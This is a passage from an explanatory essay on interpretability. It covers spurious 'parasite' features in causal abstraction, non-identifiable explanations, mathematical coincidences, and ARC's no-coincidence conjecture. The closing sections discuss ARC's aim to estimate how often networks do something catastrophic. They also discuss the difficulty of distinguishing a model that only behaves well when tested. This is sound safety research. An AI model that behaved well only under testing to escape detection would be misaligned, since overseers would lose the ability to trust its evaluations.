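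Their other example is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a standard benchmark includes the hypothesis that it has an internal variable for carrying the one. To test this, a researcher could run the model on 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and replace the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't. The answer should drop to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly larger class of maps found one that worked well.

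The model hardly seems to use it. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers also moved the activations around within those two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they ran the same check on a real rule, that a singular subject takes a singular verb, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced the correct verb.

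These checks have limits. Other parts of a model can compensate when something is missing, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the model didn't use what the researchers removed. The model may also represent the carry in some other form. And the definition of a parasite feature depends on the two directions being causally independent, which the researchers say is hard to define for a neural network. We know from English grammar that the directions in the gender example are independent, but in a less familiar task, that may be what the researcher is trying to find out.

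### Why more data can't choose between explanations

An explanation is identifiable if enough evidence would single it out. The four-bit task shows how this can fail. The algorithm compared x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. Comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, or x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃, always gives the same answer, because in each case the answer is yes exactly when the number of ones is even. All three algorithms are right on all 16 possible inputs, so even testing every input would not single one out.

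Swaps can sometimes settle the question. In the hand-built network, they support the original pairing because the first layer no longer contains the information that the other two algorithms need. But if a network meets the five assumptions and the map is unrestricted, all three algorithms also pass every swap.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could examine every candidate explanation. They found many incompatible explanations for the same network. Different circuits (subsets of the network's units and connections) could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also align with one network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

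*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this problem from estimation error, which includes the differences between results from different samples or random starting weights. More data reduce estimation error, but they can't distinguish two explanations that make the same prediction for every observation the method can make. If the observations are too limited to distinguish the explanations, researchers can narrow the range of explanations they allow. If a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions.

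Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid part of the problem by testing whether two models run the same algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then measure how well a linear function maps one model's activations to another's. Two models count as equivalent if each is as similar to the other as to its own variants.

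To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. The four algorithms that sort the numbers had an average score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the two that count them. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method relies on linear similarity, so it also depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

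### The case for keeping causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it refutes causal abstraction. Even a strange map gives exact control over the network, because someone with the map can set one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone and know what the network will answer. They regard this as enough for a minimal notion of implementation, though not for a good explanation. They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than this kind of control if the aim were to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, which requires a map that matches how the system itself works.

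A user can control the network through the map, whereas the labels on Putnam's rock give no way to change what the rock does next. But the control is exact because the map from the proof already contains the algorithm's answer, which the user has to know before making the network produce it.

They also suggest that the strange maps are hard to find in practice, saying that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with RevNets. That was true of only one algorithm, which copies the first item of the equality task into a variable. Its alignment stayed at about 50%, while the other algorithms aligned almost perfectly.

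Their stronger argument is about prediction. In a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two others might be given prices in Turkish lira. If the model converts the new prices into the variable it used before, the algorithm explains why it still succeeds.

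### Testing on new inputs

Testing on new inputs can expose some false matches, depending on how those inputs differ from the old ones. The RevNets that scored 100% on untrained Pythia models had passed a test on held-out sentences, but those sentences used the same names as the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the giver.

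Testing on new words does not expose every parasite feature. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive. The researchers trained a map to make the subject control the answer, so that entertainment meant positive and food meant negative, whatever the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping between food and entertainment still made the chosen answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The false link carries over because the model distinguishes food from entertainment, and positive from negative, for new words too.

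A better test would use inputs for which the proposed algorithm and a false link predict different results. Ordinary sentences are enough here, because the model's output depends on their adjectives. For the carry, the model's ordinary answers are already correct, so the researcher needs another prediction that would hold only if the carry variable were real.

### Charging for complicated maps

Another remedy is to penalize the map's complexity. The answer sheet for 1,000 inputs needs about 999,000 bits, while a rotation of 16 units needs 3,840 (120 numbers at 32 bits each). Any reasonable penalty would rule out the map in the proof. Maps between these extremes are harder to judge, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies another layer. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who used probes had the same argument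 and never settled it.

Comparing the network with random copies of it partly addresses this problem, as it does for probes. An eight-layer RevNet scores about the same on the trained and untrained Pythia models, so its score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

A heavy penalty on complex maps can also reject true explanations. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a length. No linear map can properly separate the symbol from its position. Geiger and colleagues know of no similar case in a large language model, but a researcher who allowed only linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

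Penalizing complexity does almost nothing against parasite features. The maps in the carry experiment had only three more adjustable numbers than a rotation, which adds 96 bits at 32 bits each. Sutter and colleagues exposed the parasite features by searching for algorithms known to be false. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the sum by each whole number from 1 to 9, although a carry in these sums can only be worth 10. Every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy.

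## Coincidences in mathematics and in circuits

A new sample or a new set of random weights could have shown that many of the patterns in earlier sections were spurious. Mathematics doesn't allow that check, because the digits of e^π are the same every time someone calculates them. When people call a mathematical fact a coincidence, they usually mean that it looks improbable and has no known explanation. To estimate how improbable it is, we can treat the digits as if they were random and count the formulas that someone might have tried.

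### Formulas that almost give whole numbers

The value of e^π − π is about 19.9991. A random number comes that close to a whole number about once in 556 tries. But joining three constants (e, π or a digit from 1 to 9, with at least one e or π) by any two of the operations +, −, ×, ÷ and raising to a power gives about 15,000 expressions as simple as this one. About 27 of them should come this close by chance, or somewhat fewer because some are equivalent, so the match doesn't need a special explanation.

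For decades nobody knew of one, but in 2023 A. Doman found a partial explanation. It starts from an exact identity:

(8π − 2)e^(−π) + (32π − 2)e^(−4π) + (72π − 2)e^(−9π) + … = 1.

The first term is already 0.9997, so e^π is close to 8π − 2, and e^π − π is close to 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, 7π − 2 is close to 20. Its value is 19.991. The true value of e^π − π is ten times closer to 20 because the small errors in these two approximations nearly cancel, and that cancellation still looks like luck.

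π⁴ + π⁵ is 403.428776 and e⁶ is 403.428793, and there is no known reason for them to be so close. Among sums of two powers of e or π with exponents up to nine, the chance that any comes this close to a third such power is about 1 in 35,000. But many other kinds of formula would have been just as striking, and a computer can try billions of them.

The number e^(π√163) is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. It equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, and a random number comes that close to a whole number about 1.5 times in a trillion. The formula has eight symbols, counting the implied multiplication sign but not the brackets. The ten digits, e, π, the five operations and the square root sign can form about 11 billion strings of that length. Most of these strings are meaningless, but even if every one were a formula, the chance that any came so close would be only about 1 in 60.

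Here the reason is well understood. It involves the j-function, which number theorists write as a series:

j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + ….

When q = −e^(−π√163), the value of j is exactly −640,320³. It is a whole number because a certain number system built from √−163 has unique factorization into primes, as ordinary whole numbers do. Putting q into the series and rearranging gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884e^(−π√163) + ….

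The first two terms are whole numbers, and the third is about 7.5 × 10^−13, which matches the observed gap. The same argument correctly predicts that e^(π√67) differs from a whole number by about 0.0000013 and e^(π√43) by about 0.0002.

### Kolmogorov complexity

One way to judge a numerical coincidence is to compare the bits needed to pick out the formula with the bits of agreement it achieves. Picking e^π − π from 15,000 expressions takes about 14 bits, but its closeness to 20 accounts for only 9. Picking e^(π√163) takes at most 33 bits, and its closeness to an integer accounts for 39.

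Kolmogorov complexity extends this idea from formulas to computer programs. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a fixed general-purpose computer. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of a string of zeros, which has very low complexity. The first million digits of π also have very low complexity, even though they look random, because a short program can calculate them. A truly random string has a complexity about equal to its length.

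Calude and Longo relied on the fact that few strings can be compressed much, which follows from counting programs. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so the number of programs shorter than n − m bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−m−1) = 2^(n−m) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 bits has a program shorter than 980 bits. A program much shorter than its string is therefore good evidence of structure. This evidence needs no further correction for the number of programs searched, because the bound already counts every program of that length or less.

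The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. That amount hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but it could easily exceed the six-bit advantage of e^(π√163) over its formula. The proof from the j-function is therefore much better evidence than the bit count.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but no program that short can output such a string. So although finding a short program that outputs a string proves that the string has structure, failing to find one doesn't prove that it has none.

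### Monstrous moonshine

In 1978 the mathematician John McKay (not the McKay who tested the Bible code) noticed another coincidence involving the j-function's coefficient 196,884, which is one more than 196,883. The smaller number comes from the monster, a mathematical group of about 8 × 10^53 symmetries. Apart from the trivial case in which every symmetry does nothing, the monster can act only on a space of at least 196,883 dimensions. Nobody had yet proved that the monster existed when McKay noticed the match.

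No known theory connected the monster with the j-function, and many mathematicians thought the match was an accident. John Conway named the subject "moonshine", a word that also means nonsense. Their doubt was reasonable because if number theorists and group theorists each had a table of 1,000 six-digit numbers, there would be a million pairs to compare, and by chance about three would differ by at most one.

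John Thompson then checked the next coefficients against the monster's next dimensions, which are 21,296,876 and 842,609,326:

21,493,760 = 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876

864,299,970 = 2 × 1 + 2 × 196,883 + 21,296,876 + 842,609,326.

Adding enough ones gives any total, so these sums are impressive only because the multipliers are small. If each dimension may appear at most twice, the first line has 27 possible sums, and the chance that one of them equals the coefficient is about 1 in 800,000. For the second line, the chance is about 1 in 11 million. McKay had already picked out the two lists, so these coefficients served as held-out data.

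The dimensions describe how the monster's "do nothing" symmetry acts. In 1979 Conway and Simon Norton made a similar series for each of the monster's 194 types of symmetry and conjectured that every series was a special function of the same kind as j. In the 1980s Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built an infinite-dimensional space on which the monster acts, in layers whose dimensions are the coefficients of j. Richard Borcherds proved in 1992 that this space has the properties Conway and Norton had predicted. The layer with 196,884 dimensions consists of the monster's 196,883-dimensional space and one more dimension that the monster leaves unchanged, which accounts for the extra 1.

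Some matches in the theory still have no known explanation. Of the 194 series, 171 are distinct, and they span a space of 163 dimensions. The number 163 also appears in e^(π√163), but nobody has found a convincing link between the two. A theory with this many numbers in it will probably repeat a three-digit number somewhere by chance.

### Why a proof doesn't need a correction

A wide search does not weaken a checked proof. Borcherds's proof is equally sound however many tables McKay had looked through. The same applies to the computer-checked Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, which showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it, but the result needs no correction for their number.

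The same is true of a counterexample. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that the company's AI model Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another point by means of polynomials. If such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, the conjecture implies that it never sends two points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints the map that Alpöge posted, which sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

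(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's volume factor (the Jacobian determinant) is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, and they didn't need to know how many maps the model had tried to do so.

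### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians also trust many statements they can't prove. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in π in the long run. Among the first million decimals, the digit 3 appears 100,229 times, less than one standard deviation from the expected 100,000. A count of 110,000 would be 33 standard deviations too high.

According to Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this trust with the general principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Nobody sees any reason for one digit to be more common than the others in π, so mathematicians assume that none is. The principle doesn't imply that a pattern will continue. If 3 made up 11% of the first million digits, there would be a reason for the excess, but it might apply only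 to those digits.

A mathematical pattern can have a plausible explanation without having a proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to be more common than those that leave 1. The usual explanation is that the quantity that naturally balances between the two groups includes the squares of primes as well as the primes. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so that group needs fewer primes to keep the balance. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this example in 2025, the only proof still depended on strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

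### A version for circuits

The principle is too vague to prove or refute, because "outrageous" and "reason" have no exact meaning. ARC's computational version makes both precise for reversible circuits. A circuit passes bits through a sequence of gates, and it is reversible if each gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the input can always be recovered from the output. The circuits have 3n wires, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

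Take n = 20. About a trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of them has about one chance in a million (2^20) of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should therefore do so, and the chance that none does is roughly

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

or about 1 in 10^455,000.

Even a search through every circuit would almost certainly not find such a coincidence by luck. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 20 there are 8,000 gates, and about 231,000 bits are enough to specify them and their wiring, so there are at most about 2^231,000 circuits. The chance that a given circuit has the property by luck is about 1 in 2^1,500,000. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them does is less than 1 in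 2^1,200,000.

Some circuits do have it, though. If a circuit just reverses every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The estimate fails for this circuit because it has a simple structure, and ARC conjectures that structure is always responsible. More exactly, the conjecture is that a checking program exists with these properties:

- It receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, and its running time is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. (Trying every relevant input would take exponentially long.)
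- For every circuit with the property, it accepts some reasonably short explanation.
- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

The last condition allows mistakes because an explanation may make the coincidence plausible without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The scrambled part has 2^n inputs ending in n zeros. On average, one of them gives an output that also ends in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about 37%. The checker has to accept the circuits where none does, and "the first n bits never change" may be the only explanation available for them. If so, the checker will also accept similar circuits where at least one does.

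If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists and ARC think this is false.

ARC first tried simpler coincidences, such as a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But this isn't surprising, because many kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output. A checker could also catch most exceptions by trying a few inputs.

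Kolmogorov complexity alone would not give a useful explanation. Any circuit with the property could be described by its position in a list of all such circuits, and the rarer the property, the shorter the description. But making the list would require testing every circuit, and the description would give no reason why this one passed. The time limit on the checker excludes such explanations.

### Objections to the conjecture

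In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader objects that with enough chances, some coincidence is bound to happen by luck. An ARC researcher replies that a coincidence needs a reason only if it is too rare to expect by luck, given how many cases were searched. The circuit property was chosen to be so rare that luck should not produce it in any large circuit.

Another critic argues that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that establishes them. Kurt Gödel showed that some fairly short statements have enormously long proofs in a given formal system, and the critic expects any system of informal explanations to have similar gaps. ARC answers that its checker needs only a sign of structure that random circuits lack, rather than a proof. This answer makes the conjecture weaker but doesn't show that every case has such a sign.

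The history of mathematics is also weaker support than it seems, because moonshine became famous when it turned out to have an explanation, while most coincidences that are never explained are forgotten. ARC has some evidence without this bias. It sampled small circuits at random from those with the property and found that the structure responsible was obvious. But the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow, and small circuits may not be a good guide to large ones.

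The conjecture may be impossible to settle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) leans toward the view that it is false, but points out that a refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it should be very hard to find. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has the property by chance.

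### From circuits to neural networks

ARC cares about circuits because a trained neural network is also surprising, in that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. If every such surprise has a reason, some explanation of the network's success must exist, though it may be as large as the network and unreadable to people. ARC wants a program to use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. Several explanations might fit the same network, but as long as the estimates were accurate, that would matter less here than in a search for the network's one true algorithm.

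The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is then 10^−18, so finding a case by random testing would take about 10^18 trials. Someone who knows the failures are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total.

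In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for random networks that could replace the random circuits. The networks' outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent, because otherwise a coincidence among them would not be surprising. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet this requirement because ReLU never gives a negative value. Even two inputs at right angles have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, and the correlation keeps rising in deeper layers. Subtracting about 0.4 from each ReLU output makes its average zero, and the correlations then fade with depth. For such networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose the property that no input in a given set makes every output negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain parts that nobody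 can explain.

Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation may be too hard to find. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would not uncover the explanation. ARC therefore hopes to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms.

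A former ARC researcher raises a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. If ARC accepts this fact without explanation, it needs a way to avoid accepting "the model behaves well when tested" without explanation too. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to learn simple facts about the data separately and explain everything the network computes from them. He argues that "the model always behaves well" is too complicated to count as a simple fact. ARC has not yet tested this approach.

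### Progress by 2026

ARC now works mainly on a more practical form of the idea, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, a network's average output can be estimated from its weights at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves this for networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its mean, spread and finer details of shape. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat random sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

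Random networks are the easy case, because they have no learned structure to explain. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial problem in which it has to identify structure and use it to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical for neural networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. In the comments, he adds that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.
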